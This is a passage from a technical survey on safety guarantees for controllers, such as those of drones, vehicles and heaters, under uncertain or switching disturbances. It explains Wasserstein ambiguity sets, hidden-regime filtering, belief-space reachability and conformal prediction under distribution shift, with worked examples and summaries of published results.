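Their program searches for polynomial certificates, and they tested it only on random walks. It divides the parameter range into boxes. For each box, it tries to prove either that some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 0.9 or that every strategy misses it with probability at least 0.1. With the better of two solvers, it settled 85% of the range within two and a half minutes in all three variants. In one variant, it failed to raise that to 87.5% within 15 minutes.

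### Parameters that drift slowly

A parameter that changes at a bounded rate is an intermediate case between one that stays constant and one that may jump anywhere. Suppose u changes by at most δ per step, and V changes by at most K per unit change in u. Then the drift raises V by at most Kδ per step, and adding Kδ to the allowance makes the proof valid again. In the walker example, K is 0.5, so the certificate tolerates a drift of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step.

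A speed limit is more useful if the engineer adds up the allowances directly. Let the allowance of the lane vehicle start at its calm value of 0.0005 and grow by at most 0.00001 per step as the wind picks up. Over T steps the allowances add up to at most

0.0005 T + 0.00001 · T(T − 1)/2.

For 100 steps, the bound on failure is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05, or about 0.12, compared with 0.07 if the wind stays calm. For 200 steps, it is about 0.32 instead of 0.12. The drift's contribution grows with the square of mission length, so a limit on drift speed helps most on short missions.

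### Sets of disturbance laws

An engineer may not be able to specify the regimes or the parameter, and may know only that the true disturbance distribution stays close to the nominal one. The set of distributions that a guarantee must then cover is called an ambiguity set. It is often defined as all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the nominal one.

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two probability laws is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one law into the other. The distance of order 2 uses the root mean square instead of the average. A Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every law within distance θ of the nominal law μ.

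Suppose that V at the next state changes by at most L for each unit of change in the disturbance w. Moving probability by an average distance of at most θ then changes the expectation by at most Lθ:

E_ν[V(next state)] ≤ E_μ[V(next state)] + Lθ for every law ν in the ball.

This also holds for balls of order 2, because a root mean square is never smaller than an average. The failure probability within T steps is therefore at most b + (c + Lθ)T. The law may change at every step and may depend on the past. In the earlier example of persistent gusts, each 1 centimetre to the left or right, the law of the next gust given the last one is the assumed law with 40% of the probability moved by 2 centimetres. The order-1 distance between the two laws is 0.8 centimetres, so a ball of that radius around the assumed law contains the law of the persistent gusts.

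A storm requires a much larger ball. For two Gaussians with mean zero, the distance of order 2 is the difference between their standard deviations. A ball centred on a calm law with standard deviation 0.1 metres therefore needs a radius of 0.3 metres to include a storm with standard deviation 0.4 metres. That ball also contains laws very different from the storm, such as the calm law with a steady push of 0.3 metres to one side, or with an extra gust of 3 metres in one step out of a hundred.

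Whether the extra laws cost much depends on the method. For the lane vehicle, the next value of V is (x/2 + w)², whose slope reaches 2 at the edge of the lane. With a ball of radius 1 centimetre, the term Lθ is 0.02 per step, 40 times the calm allowance, and the bound exceeds 1 within 48 steps. But the steep slope applies only at the edge. For a ball of order 2, the worst expectation has an exact formula,

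(√(x²/4 + σ²) + θ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the nominal gusts. With σ² = 0.0005 and θ equal to 1 centimetre, the allowance rises only to about 0.00105, and the bound for 100 steps is 0.125. A radius of about 7.8 centimetres takes in the storm, with its standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the allowance is then 0.01004. The storm alone needs 0.01. So in this example the extra laws cost almost nothing, and the loss comes from applying the storm allowance at every step.

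An engineer can avoid that loss by giving each regime its own ball and keeping the limits on switching. With a radius of 1 centimetre around both laws, the allowances become 0.00105 and 0.0121. If storms begin with probability 0.005 to 0.02 and end with probability 0.05, the bound from a calm start is about 0.44. This bound allows for errors in the laws and switching probabilities, and for changes in both during the mission.

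*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for linear systems with linear controllers. It finds the controller and a quadratic certificate together by solving a single convex optimisation problem, a type for which solvers reliably find the best solution. The average of a quadratic certificate depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise, so the ambiguity set contains all distributions with mean zero and covariance close to a nominal one. The paper assumes that the noise distribution is constant, but its condition applies at each step separately, so the proof also covers a covariance that varies within the set.

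### What this means for a neural certificate

For a neural certificate, the simplest ambiguity set restricts the probabilities of the verifier's disturbance cells. In the first example of this check, with bounds of 5, 2 and 5 on three cells, the box passed with a value of 2.3, below the limit of 2.4. If the probability of each outer cell can be as high as 0.1 instead of 0.05, the worst case is 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.6 and the box fails. The verifier doesn't need to compute anything new about the networks to check this.

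A Wasserstein ball needs finer cells. Neighbouring cells touch, so the verifier's calculation lets probability move from one to the next without using up any of the radius, and cells much wider than the radius would make the bound useless. The alternative is to use the term Lθ, but high success probabilities require steep certificates, which make this term large. If the initial and unsafe states are a metre apart, a certificate for a success probability of 0.99 must rise by at least 99 per metre somewhere between them. For gusts that shift the vehicle directly, a radius of 1 centimetre then makes Lθ at least 0.99 at each step. V is at most 1 at the start and cannot fall below 0, so at most 0.01 is left for the decrease that the proof requires. Computing slopes separately for each box would help, since V can be less steep where it is low.

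### A game at every step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, compute the worst case over a Wasserstein ball without using slopes. They treat control as a game. At each step the controller picks a command, and an opponent who sees the state and the command then picks any disturbance law in the ball. The best guaranteed probability of success follows from working backwards, as in the exact recursion for a known law:

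v_t(x) = max over commands a of the smallest E_ν[v_{t+1}(f(x, a, w))] over all laws ν in the ball.

As before, v is 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. The inner problem ranges over infinitely many laws, but a dual form reduces it to a search over a single number λ ≥ 0. If the nominal law puts probability p_i on the values w_i, the smallest expectation over a ball of order 1 equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of −λθ + Σ_i p_i · min over w of [v_{t+1}(f(x, a, w)) + λ|w − w_i|].

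Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance for moving probability. The opponent moves each w_i to the point where the harm minus the penalty for the move is greatest.

Suppose that the nominal law puts all probability on w = 0, that the system succeeds unless w is at least 0.5, and that the radius θ is 0.1. Moving a share m of the probability to 0.5 uses up 0.5m of the radius, so the opponent can move at most a fifth of it, and the worst-case success probability is 0.8. The dual form gives the same value, since −0.1λ + min(1, 0.5λ) is largest at λ = 2, where it equals 0.8.

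This recursion, like the exact one, needs a grid that becomes too large in high dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also define a robust barrier certificate, which must satisfy the expected-decrease condition for the worst law in the ball. In its simplest form, it proves the familiar bound b + cT. They compute these certificates for polynomial systems and leave neural certificates to future work, noting that the worst-case expectation makes the search harder.

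Chen and colleagues compared two ways of building a controller to heat a room. The controller had 12 steps to warm the room from about 23.7 to about 24.5 degrees while keeping it between 23 and 26. At each step, a random disturbance, drawn uniformly, changed the temperature by up to 0.12 degrees either way. Both methods had only a few samples of this disturbance. One used a Wasserstein ball around the samples, and the other used the samples alone. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times for each sample size. A repetition succeeded if the true probability of reaching the target was above 90% from every starting temperature they checked.

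| Samples | Radius (degrees) | Success rate, robust controller | Success rate, non-robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

The test favours robustness for a reason unrelated to changing conditions. To save energy, both controllers left the heater off whenever they calculated that the chance of success would stay at or above 90%. The controller that relied fully on its samples therefore had no margin for error.

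The guarantee does not fully explain the robust controller's success. With 40 samples, the average distance between the samples and the true law is about 0.012 degrees, more than twice the ball's radius, so the ball usually did not contain the true law. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not guarantee the 100% success rate, because it assumes that the ball contains the true law. The disturbance also followed the same law throughout, so the experiment tested protection against an unknown law but not a changing one.

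In the one-dimensional test, a state had to stay above −2 for 40 steps with probability at least 90%. Both controllers were robust. The one with a radius of 0.1 succeeded in 99.3% of 10,000 simulated runs, and the one with a radius of 0.01 succeeded in 91.8% of another 10,000. The larger radius produced a more cautious controller, which at state 0 pushed away from the boundary with a force of 1.89 instead of 1.52. Again the formal guarantee did not apply, because the true disturbance was spread over an interval of length 5 and the nominal law consisted of five sampled points. No five points can come within 0.1 of such a law.

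### Fixed and varying laws

If the disturbance law can be anything in the ball at each step, and can depend on the state and the command, the value of the game is exactly the best probability that any controller can guarantee. If the law is unknown but constant, that value is still a valid guarantee, but a conservative one, because the game lets the opponent change the law mid-run.

Suppose a drone passes a wall on its left at one step and a wall on its right at the next. At each step a gust pushes it left with probability q and right with probability 0.1 − q, and it crashes if the push is toward the wall. The engineer knows only that q lies between 0.02 and 0.08. If q is constant, a higher risk at one wall means a lower risk at the other, and the drone crashes with probability at most 9.8%. In the game, the opponent can change q between steps, so it picks q = 0.08 at the left wall and q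 = 0.02 at the right one, which raises the crash probability to 15.4%.

Working backwards treats each step separately, so the worst law at one step may differ from the worst law at the next. Requiring a constant law for the whole run would rule this out, but Chen and colleagues explain that it turns the many small problems into one with far too many variables. They leave this case to future work.

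Even a varying law may be less harmful than the opponent in the game, because weather does not react to the drone. If the drone picks at random which wall to pass first, no schedule of winds set in advance makes it crash with probability above 9.8%. The game still gives a crash probability of 15.4%, because the opponent sees which wall is coming. The game is exact for conditions that can depend on the vehicle's position or actions, such as terrain or other drivers who respond to it.

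### Limits on the whole disturbance sequence

One can also put a single limit on the entire sequence of disturbances. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety filter, which lets a fast controller run and hands control to a cautious backup when necessary. The fast controller could be a neural network, because the filter only simulates it.

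Their ambiguity set uses the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, which is the greatest distance that any part of the probability has to move. A radius β means that one can pair every real disturbance sequence with a nominal one at most β away. Let H be the smallest safety margin in a run, and suppose that H changes by at most L_H for each unit of change in the sequence. If a real run fails, its margin is below zero, so the margin of its nominal partner is at most L_H β. Hence

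worst-case failure probability ≤ nominal probability that H ≤ L_H β.

The filter needs samples only from the nominal law. At each step it simulates many runs for each possible handover time, counts those whose margin is too small, and picks the latest handover time that passes a statistical test. In an experiment with a simulated racing car, L_H was 2 and β was 0.25, so a run counted as a failure if the car came within half a metre of the edge of the track.

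The radius β bounds the shift of the whole disturbance sequence, not the shift at each step. With the usual Euclidean distance, a shift of 1 centimetre at each of 100 steps moves the sequence by 10 centimetres. The opponent can also put the whole shift into a single gust. The set excludes rare but enormous gusts, which a ball of order 2 allows. No finite β covers a change from a calm Gaussian to a stormy one, because the tails would have to move without limit. If both distributions are cut off at four standard deviations, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 metres requires a radius of 1.2 metres for each gust, compared with 0.3 metres for a ball of order 2.

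Cherenson and colleagues first tested the filter with a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles. From 25 starting points, 96% of runs with the filter were safe, compared with 4% to 28% for four other methods. For two of those methods, they counted runs in which the solver found no solution as unsafe. With noise from recorded driving data, the racing car completed half a lap in 92% of 50 runs with the filter and 76% without it. For a simulated fighter jet in a canyon, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 40% to 88%. The racing car and the jet had no verified backup controller, so the theory covers them only over a short horizon, which was half a second for the car.

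The guarantee applies to each handover decision separately. The racing car makes about 900 of these decisions in half a lap, so the risk of failure accumulates. In the obstacle tests, only 12% of whole runs were safe when the filter allowed a failure probability of 0.5 at each decision. Limiting the failure probability for a whole run requires much stricter limits on each decision, which makes the vehicle use the backup more often.

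A similar gap appears when the ambiguity set describes the state instead of the disturbance. Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, put a Wasserstein ball around the law of the vehicle's state at each moment. An adaptive controller continually corrects for unmodelled forces and guarantees a radius for the ball in advance, without samples of the state. A planner then keeps the probability of hitting an obstacle below a chosen level at each planning time. But if that level is 1% and there are 100 planning times, the probability of a collision during the run could be anywhere from 1%, if the same few runs are in danger each time, to 100%.

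## What if the controller cannot tell which regime it is in?

Few drones carry a sensor that detects the wind regime. The controller must either use the same rule in calm and stormy air or infer the regime from its effects on the drone.

If the network uses only the state x, the bounds for known switching probabilities still hold, because the certificate can depend on a regime that the drone never observes. If the starting regime is also unknown, the bound is the average of the bounds for each starting regime, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if the failure probability is at most 0.20 from a calm start and 0.36 from a storm start, and the drone has a 1% chance of starting in a storm, it fails with probability at most 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.36, or about 0.20.

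A controller that adapts to the disturbance regime has to estimate it, and its commands depend on that estimate. The estimator is therefore part of the closed loop, so the safety proof has to cover estimation errors.

### A filter for the hidden regime

Suppose the controller measures its state exactly and knows the physics, so that after each step it can calculate the gust w that it has just met. Let p be the probability of a storm before the gust and q the probability after it. By Bayes' rule,

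q = p L(w) / (p L(w) + 1 − p),

where L(w) is the density of w in a storm divided by its density in calm air. The regime may switch before the next gust. If storms continue with probability 0.95 and begin with probability 0.01, the next value of p is

0.95 q + 0.01 (1 − q).

Let the gusts follow a bell curve with mean zero and a variance of 1 in calm air and 9 in a storm. Then L(w) = e^(4w²/9)/3, so a gust of size 3 is 18.2 times as likely in a storm. Starting from p = 0.01, two such gusts in a row have the following effect:

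1. The first gust gives q = 0.182/(0.182 + 0.99), or about 0.16.
2. Allowing for a switch hardly changes this, so p is again about 0.16.
3. The second gust gives q = 2.84/(2.84 + 0.84), or about 0.77.

A third gust of size 3 would raise the probability to 0.98. Gusts smaller than about 1.6 lower it, and about 40% of storm gusts are that small, so the filter's estimate can fall during a storm.

An engineer has two ways to certify a controller π(x, p) that uses this filter. The first is a certificate V(x, p) that does not depend on the regime, which works if the filter has the correct laws and switching probabilities. In that case, given everything observed so far, the next gust follows a mixture of the calm and storm laws with weights 1 − p and p, so the pair (x, p) is a Markov process. The second is a certificate that depends on x, p and the true regime. Its proof treats the filter as a fixed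 rule for updating p, so it holds even if the filter's laws and switching probabilities are wrong, as long as those used in the proof are correct. Either way, p adds a dimension to the space that the verifier has to cover with boxes.

### The cost of recognition delay

The controller chooses each command before the gust arrives, so the calm controller handles the first storm step even if the filter is perfect. If p is 0.01, only a gust larger than about 3.6 immediately raises the storm probability above one half. Just under a quarter of storm gusts are that large, and in calm air such a gust comes about once in 2,900 steps. Switching controllers at a lower storm probability shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

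This delay reduces safety by an amount that depends on the allowances. In the running example, the certificate starts at 0.02 or below, and its allowance is 0.0005 in calm air and 0.01 in a storm. Suppose a cautious controller reduces the storm allowance to 0.002 and is no worse in calm air. Each storm step before the storm is recognized then adds an extra 0.008 to the bound. Suppose also that each storm gust leads to recognition with probability 1/3, and that the controller then stays cautious until the storm ends. A mission of 100 steps that starts in calm air has about 13.9 storm steps on average, and about 2.3 of them come before recognition.

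| Controller | Bound on failure from a calm start |
|---|---|
| Never adapts | 0.20 |
| Adapts after recognising the storm | 0.11 |
| Knows the regime at every step | 0.09 |

The gusts that reveal a storm also push the vehicle furthest off course. The calculation is still valid because each allowance holds at every state.

The controller takes longer to tell regimes apart when they are more alike. If the storm's standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 3, each storm gust provides on average a thirteenth as much evidence, measured by the change in log odds. A milder storm usually does less harm per step, but a regime can be hard to recognise and still be dangerous. If a regime differs from calm air only by a rare gust that throws the vehicle out of its lane, the controller cannot detect the regime until the first such gust, which also ends the mission.

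### Reachability over beliefs

With noisy sensors, the controller is uncertain about the position as well as the regime. Lesser and Oishi (2014) derived the exact recursion for this case in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Their controller receives noisy readings of the state and the mode and must maximise the probability of staying in a safe set K for N steps.

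The controller could base its commands on all past readings and commands, but this record grows at every step. It can instead use a belief, a probability distribution over the present state and mode, which summarises the record. The belief is enough for maximising a sum of rewards but not for safety, which depends on the whole path. Suppose a vehicle is at A with probability 0.6 and at B with probability 0.4, but half of the paths to A passed through the unsafe set and none of the paths to B did. One command protects the vehicle only at A and another only at B. A controller using only the belief would choose the first command, but the probability of being safe throughout is 0.3 with the first and 0.4 with the second.

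Lesser and Oishi therefore use a modified belief σ(x, i). It is the density for being at state x in mode i and having been safe at every earlier step. After a command u and a reading y, the new density is proportional to

Pr(y | x′, j) × Σ_i ∫_K τ(x′, j | x, i, u) σ(x, i) dx,

where τ is the probability density of moving from (x, i) to (x′, j). This is the regime filter again, except that the integral covers only K and so drops every path that has left it. At the final step, the value of σ is its total over K. At earlier steps, it is the best expected value that any command can achieve at the next step, averaged over the possible readings. If the controller measures x exactly, it knows whether it has stayed safe, and the storm probability p is enough.

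Engineers often design an estimator first and then a controller that treats the best estimate as the truth. Lesser and Oishi point out that separating the two designs may not be optimal for this problem, and that treating the estimate as the truth may overstate the probability of safety. In the filter example, the probability of a storm after the first gust is 0.16, so the best estimate is calm. Suppose the ordinary command fails with probability 0.001 in calm air and 0.5 in a storm, while a cautious command fails with probability 0.02 in both. A controller that assumes calm air would choose the ordinary command, which fails with probability of about 0.08, about four times that of the cautious one.

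Commands also affect what the controller learns. In an experiment in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026), a robot with an uncertain position located itself on a map by bumping into walls. This would serve no purpose for a controller that treated its estimated position as exact.

### How far the recursion can be computed

The recursion has to assign a value to each of infinitely many possible σ. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, prove that with finitely many commands and readings, the value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of σ. Each function corresponds to a plan that fixes a command for every sequence of readings. With two commands and three possible readings, there are 2 plans for one step, 16 for two steps, 8,192 for three and about a trillion for four. Their program therefore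 keeps only the best plan it finds for each belief in a sample. The controller could follow any of the remaining plans, so discarding the others can only lower the computed probability of safety.

They tested the method on a room that must stay between 17.5 and 22 degrees for five steps. The thermometer is noisy and the heater does not always obey, but the controller knows whether the heater is on. The example therefore hides the temperature, not the mode. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) compares two approximations:

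| Representation of σ | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Cells of 0.1 degrees | 50 seconds to 27 minutes |
| Cells of 0.01 degrees | 2.5 to 30 hours |
| Sums of bell curves | 6 to 93 minutes |

The times vary mainly with how finely the program divides the thermometer readings. All versions gave nearly the same rule for the first step, which is to turn the heater off if the expected temperature is above about 18.7 degrees. But the computed safety probability fell as the grid became finer, so a coarse grid may overestimate it. Lesser and Oishi consider the methods suitable for a few modes and at most two or three continuous dimensions.

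They also formulated a problem with a hidden mode but did not solve it. A vehicle that steers by skidding has four modes, depending on which wheels slip, and a sensor identifies the mode correctly 90% of the time. Even if the starting position is known, each step can multiply the number of possible positions by four, so there could be about a million after ten steps.

Vahs and colleagues' controller represents its belief by a large set of sample states. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem that keeps a barrier function of the current belief within its limits, so it does not have to compute a plan for every belief in advance. This runs in real time for beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers. The safety guarantee covers a finite horizon and relies on calibration with sampled data. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) had earlier expressed safety in terms of the beliefs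 a system can reach, but only for systems with finitely many states.

### Barrier functions over the state and its estimate

One can also choose an estimator without asking whether it is the best one, and then prove a bound for the system that contains it. Earlier methods of this kind needed a bound on the probability of a large estimation error, which they combined with a bound on the probability that the estimate becomes unsafe. Jahanshahi, Jagtap and Zamani (2021), in *Synthesis of Partially Observed Jump-Diffusion Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, dispense with the error bound by using a nonnegative function B(x, x̂) of the true state x and its estimate x̂:

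1. B ≤ b if x and x̂ are both in the initial set.
2. B ≥ 1 if x is unsafe, whatever x̂ is.
3. For every x̂ there is a command u such that, for every x, the expected rate of change of B is at most c.

The probability of failure within time T is then at most b + cT. In the third condition, the command must work for every true state x, because the controller sees only x̂. B can be large where x and x̂ are far apart, so the condition also accounts for growing estimation errors. With a poor estimator, the proof remains valid, but there may be no function B that gives a useful bound. The method assumes that the physics and noise laws are known, that the estimator has a particular standard form, and that the first estimate lies in the initial set.

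A jump-diffusion combines continuous noise with sudden shocks at random times. The shocks change the state and come at a constant average rate, so they are not changes of regime. In Jahanshahi and colleagues' example, a controller has to keep a jet engine's state away from two unsafe regions, using only noisy measurements related to the pressure. They obtained a safety probability of at least 0.89 over 10 time units, after about 15 minutes of computation. But they imposed the conditions for this guarantee only in a bounded region, and a single shock can move the state out of it.

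When the regime is hidden, the storm probability p can replace x̂, and B is indexed by the true regime. Leaving out the true state and certifying only what the controller observes is riskier. For linear systems, *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a certificate on a compressed state carries over only if safety does not depend on any hidden component that does not decay on its own. A hidden position that keeps drifting under a steady wind would violate this condition if safety depended on it.

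### Controllers with memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers m from one step to the next, updates it with each new measurement and uses it to choose the command. Such a network can learn to respond differently to calm and storm without any explicit information about regimes. However, it may not contain anything an engineer could read as a storm probability.

In principle, the proof works the same way with a memory m. Because the memory follows a fixed update rule, the certificate can depend on x, the true regime and m, and it must satisfy the same expected-decrease condition as before. The difficulty is the size of m, since a memory of 64 numbers adds 64 dimensions for the verifier to cover, compared with one for the storm probability.

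Existing verifiers for recurrent controllers mostly solve easier problems. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute the exact set of states that a closed loop can reach, but without random disturbances. Their description of this set grows with network size and the number of steps, so they also offer a simpler, larger set. They illustrate this trade-off with a network of 10 hidden neurons over five steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends interval bounds to networks with memory by propagating them through time.

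Bounds of this kind can include memory values that no real history produces. To measure how much this matters, Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that steer through small grids with obstacles. They estimated the share of memory values for which the network chooses a move that leads to a collision. On a 4 × 4 grid, the share was 24% when they sampled all memory values equally and 1.4% when they kept only values that a classifier trained on recorded histories classified as possible. An exact calculation also gave 1.4%. On an 8 × 8 grid, the sampled shares were 21% and 13%, respectively.

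These percentages are not the probability of a collision during a run, because they do not account for how often each memory value occurs. The classifier also learns only from histories recorded in training, so after a change of regime it may reject as impossible the memory values that an unfamiliar storm would produce.

A controller can sometimes stay safe without identifying the hidden condition. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, describe a robot that must pass through one of two doors in a wall, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It measures its height only once, with an error of +1 or −1, and never learns which. The robot stores the reading, adds its later movements and steers the total to 1.5. Its true height is then 0.5 or 2.5, both of which are inside a door.

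The proof depends on a relation between the memory and the hidden state: the true height is always either one more or one less than the remembered total. A cruder relation that also allowed the heights in between would include the wall, and the proof would fail. Pan and colleagues' program finds such relations automatically and settled 29 of 30 test problems, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. It proves worst-case safety, so it gives no failure probabilities, and it builds its own controllers instead of verifying neural ones.

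*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural controller that infers hidden conditions, such as friction, from recent motion. A shield rejects commands whose predicted outcome is too close to danger. The conditions typically change between runs, not during them. The theory bounds the long-run average rate of unsafe steps, and the bound depends on the prediction error. Because this bound applies to an average, it does not limit the probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step.

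Past data can also mislead a controller about a hidden condition. If human drivers slow down on ice that the car's sensors cannot detect, their records make slow driving appear to cause skids. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) uses causal reinforcement learning to separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which people chose it. The certificate uses the resulting estimate of long-term risk to select commands that keep the risk within a set tolerance. Jing and Nakahira tested it in simulations.

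## Do guarantees calibrated on data survive a change of regime?

Most of the proofs so far assume a disturbance law or a set of laws. Conformal prediction instead uses recorded runs, and treats the neural controller, the machine and the weather together as a black box. It works even for networks too large to verify, but the recorded runs must resemble the next run in a precise sense.

### Split conformal prediction

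Suppose the wind pushes a drone off its planned paths. An engineer records 19 missions and notes the drone's largest distance from its path in each one, in centimetres:

12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 36, 40, 47.

These are the calibration scores. The engineer wants a radius that the next mission's score exceeds with probability at most α = 0.1. The standard rule sets the radius to the kth smallest of N scores, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*). Here k = 18, so the radius is 40 centimetres. If every planned path stays more than 40 centimetres from all obstacles, the drone misses them all with probability at least 0.9. The method is called split because it keeps the calibration missions apart from the training data.

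The proof assumes that the 20 scores, 19 recorded and one future, are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The future score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. Scores from independent missions with the same distribution are exchangeable, and the engineer doesn't need to know that distribution.

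Whole missions have to be exchangeable, but the individual time steps within a mission do not. Gusts may persist and the weather may switch mid-flight, as long as such switches have the same probabilities in past and future missions.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of 19 missions gives a radius that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore replace α with the stricter α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this lowers α from 0.1 to 0.052, and the radius is the 948th smallest score. With 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, this radius covers at least 90% of future missions.

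### What a change of regime does to the coverage

Suppose all 19 missions took place in calm air, and a storm doubles every error. A stormy mission stays within 40 centimetres only if its error in calm air would have been at most 20 centimetres. Five of the 19 recorded missions meet that limit, so coverage falls from 90% to about 26%. Recording more calm missions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the calm radius more precise.

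If one mission in ten is stormy, both in the records and in the future, the missions are exchangeable and the 90% coverage guarantee holds across all missions. But the stormy missions may account for all the misses, so coverage in a storm could be zero.

Changing the controller also changes the distribution of the data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which a state x must not fall below zero. The model predicts that a command u changes x at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. In the calibration runs, the command is always the same negative number, so x rises and every run is safe. The engineer measures the model's error in these runs and builds it into a new controller as a safety margin. Near zero, the new controller gives a positive command to raise x, but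 this drives x below zero.

An engineer who installs a more cautious controller when a storm begins therefore has two reasons to distrust the old scores.

### Enlarging the quantile

Robust conformal prediction chooses a radius that works for every law within a stated distance of the calibration law. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event. If the distance is at most r, a radius that covers 1 − α + r of calm missions covers at least 1 − α of the new ones. The rule stays the same except that k becomes

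(N + 1)(1 − α + r), rounded up.

With the 19 scores and r = 0.05, k is 19 and the radius grows to 47 centimetres. For any larger r, k exceeds the number of scores, so no finite radius works. More missions would help only if r is below α. If r is above α, the new law could give more than α of its probability to arbitrarily large errors. In the storm that doubles every error, the probability of staying within 40 centimetres drops from about 0.9 to 0.26, so r is at least 0.64 and this repair fails.

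A limit on how far the scores can move works better for such a storm. If no score moves by more than ε, the engineer can add ε to the radius. Suppose calm errors never exceed 47 centimetres. Doubling them then moves no score by more than 47 centimetres, so it is enough to increase the radius from 40 to 40 + 47 = 87 centimetres. An engineer who knew that the storm doubles every error would use 80 centimetres.

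Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give a slightly more cautious formula that also lets a share ρ of the probability move any distance:

radius = Q(1 − α + ρ + (2 + ρ − α)/N) + ε,

where Q(p) is the p-quantile of the calibration scores.

A large ε leaves the planner little room. Rahaman and colleagues reduce ε by generating calibration scores for current conditions. They assume the vehicle can measure a quantity that reflects the regime, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a type of generative network also used to produce images, learns how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. The vehicle measures the quantity, generates synthetic scores for the measured value and adds a margin for the remaining difference between synthetic and real scores. Each score is the largest scaled error over all times, prediction steps and surrounding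 vehicles, so one radius covers the whole run. If the planner always finds a path, the run is free of collisions with probability at least 1 − α.

The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. Ten test environments differed from the original one in the obstacles' speeds and destinations. Five supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were not used to train it. The measured quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The target was 90% coverage.

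When the vehicle planned its path once and never corrected it, calibration on the original environment led to frequent collisions. Calibration on synthetic scores without the extra margin also led to some collisions. With the margin, the vehicle met the coverage target and was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a coverage miss does not always cause a collision.

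The theorem requires the margin to be at least as large as the true difference between synthetic and real scores. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can't be determined without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data recorded in the new environment or, failing that, in similar ones, so the margin is a guess for a kind of storm that nobody has recorded.

Speed is another limit. Planning takes about 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores brings the total to up to half a second, which is longer than the simulated vehicle's time step of an eighth of a second. The method also handles only one shift per run, and Rahaman and colleagues leave repeated shifts to future work.

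Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a similar margin when the controller changes. If changing every command by at most one unit moves a pedestrian by at most β metres, they add βv metres to the radius when commands change by at most v units. They update the controller in small stages and recalibrate after each one, so the margin only has to cover a small change.

### Adjusting the error level online

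Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method makes a prediction at every step and learns from its misses. Let α_t be the error level for the region at step t, and let err_t be 1 if the outcome falls outside the region and 0 otherwise. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

A miss lowers the level, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises the level slightly. The step size γ sets the speed. Whatever the data, even if an opponent chooses them, the share of misses over T steps satisfies

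|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

The proof is short. Once α_t falls to 0 or below, the region contains every possible outcome, so the next step is a hit and the level rises. Once α_t reaches 1, the region is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses),

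and dividing by γT gives the bound. For α = α_1 = γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.02, so there are between 30 and 70 misses.

### Fifty misses in one storm

With 95% coverage over 1,000 steps, all 50 misses may fall within one 60-step storm. The adaptive update does not prevent this. Take γ = 0.005, and suppose that the flight begins in air much calmer than in the calibration data:

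| Phase | Steps | Misses | Error level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very calm air | 940 | 0 | 0.285 |
| Storm | 60 | 50 | 0.05 |

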